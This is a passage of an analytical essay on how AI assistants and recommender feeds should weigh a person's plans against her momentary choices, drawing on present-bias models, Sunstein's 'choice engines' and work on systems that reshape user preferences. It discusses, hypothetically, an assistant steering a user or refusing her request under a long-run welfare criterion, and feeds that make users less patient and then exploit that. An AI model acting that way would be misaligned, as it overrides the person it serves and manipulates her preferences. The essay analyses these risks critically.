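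Some improvements may not require choosing between selves. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment comparing an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified" feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to constructive conversation. Over two months, the researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment of the platform. If someone enjoys the feed as much as before and approves of it more afterwards, they can accept the change both while scrolling and when looking back.

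### What each criterion would have a system do

Suppose an assistant can carry out the person's requests. In period 1 she tells it that she wants B, and in period 2 she asks for A. What it should do depends on the welfare criterion its designers adopt.

| Rule for the assistant | What it does in period 2 |
|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | Steers her towards B |
| P* | Takes no side between A and B |
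| Correct factual mistakes only | Checks that she knows what A and B offer, then gives her A |
| Follow her meta-choice | Does whatever she has told it to do when she changes her mind |
| Opportunity criterion | Keeps both options open and gives her A |

An assistant that follows the long-run criterion must first estimate β for this person, and it may mistake a change of circumstances for present bias. If she wants A because she has lost her job, steering her towards B would be harmful even by the long-run criterion. The criterion ranks outcomes but sets no limit on what a machine may do to bring them about, so it could support anything from a mild suggestion to a refusal.

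In delegated tasks, an assistant can use P* to determine when it can safely act alone. If the user always chooses tea or coffee over hot water, the assistant can rule out hot water without asking. But a feed has to put some post at the top, even if P* doesn't rank the candidates. Its designer, like the cafeteria director, influences the user even without judging which option is better.

When a person's request conflicts with her earlier plan, the obvious solution is to ask her about it. This works well when the conflict comes from missing information, because an assistant can ask whether something has changed since she made the plan. If nothing has, the assistant can ask which request should take priority, but that is a meta-choice, and her answer may depend on when she gives it. Resolving a conflict between such answers would take another meta-choice, so the assistant still faces the regress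 that Bernheim and Rangel describe.

In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argues that AI advisers, which he calls "choice engines", could save consumers money, time and ill health by making up for poor information and for biases that lead them to harm their future selves. He wants people to keep a great deal of freedom to choose, since they care about different things. He also warns that companies could use such engines to exploit consumers' biases, and that the engines may have biases of their own. Telling a driver what a car will cost to run corrects a gap in her knowledge, while giving her future fuel costs more weight than she does applies the long-run criterion. An engine that only recommended the "best" car wouldn't reveal which of these it had done.

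Unlike a tax, an assistant that remembers past conversations can remind the person of her plan just as she is about to abandon it. This leaves both options open, so it is compatible with the opportunity criterion. But reminding her only in period 2 favors the planner's preference. An even-handed assistant would also remind her in period 1, when she is planning to take B, how glad she was to have A last time.

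An assistant with a long memory of a person's plans and choices still has to decide which of them matter. If it has recorded ten plans to take B and ten choices of A, it could treat the plans as her goals and the choices as lapses, or the plans as wishful thinking and the choices as what she really likes. Even very accurate predictions of both her plans and her choices wouldn't show which interpretation is right.

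### When a system shapes the preferences it reads

All these approaches treat a person's choices as evidence of preferences that exist independently of the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that systems help create the preferences they learn from. In their example, video recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Even the way a system asks a question can influence the answer.

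Suppose a person starts with a β of 0.75. In period 2 she values B at 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, so she waits for it as planned. If a feed full of instant rewards makes her less patient, lowering her β to 0.6, she values B at only 9 and takes A. The system now records a conflict that it helped to cause. A designer who treats A as her true preference will have the feed offer more instant rewards, which may make her even less patient.

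The conflict may eventually disappear because she stops planning to take B, and so no longer chooses it at any date. If the system uses only her recent choices, P* will then rank A first. But the feed is partly responsible for this consistency, which makes it weaker evidence of what she wants. An assistant that kept steering her towards B might likewise teach her to prefer it, and her later approval would be as hard to interpret as the thanks of the woman whose friends made her practise the piano.

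One safeguard would be to judge a system by the preferences people had before they used it. This removes any reward for changing those preferences, but it also counts every new taste as harm, including a love of jazz that someone discovers through a recommendation. Judging the system by people's later preferences instead would reward it for making them want whatever is easiest to supply.

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should treat alignment, making AI systems act in accordance with human values, as controlling how systems influence preferences over time. They say changes in preferences should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These conditions rule out a feed that keeps someone watching by deceiving her. They are harder to apply when she knows how the feed works and has come to like what it offers, because the feed may have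 shaped the standards she uses when she reflects.

Experiments could at least measure the influence. Researchers could randomly assign people to different feeds, as in the Northwestern study, and ask them before and after what they planned to watch, what they watched and what they wished they had watched. If people with one feed became less patient than people with another, the difference would show the feed's effect. Researchers could then move everyone to the same feed for several months and see whether the difference lasted. If it faded and people were relieved to have their old tastes back, that would count against the feed. If the new tastes lasted and people were glad of them, those people would resemble Parfit's landowner, whose values had changed permanently.
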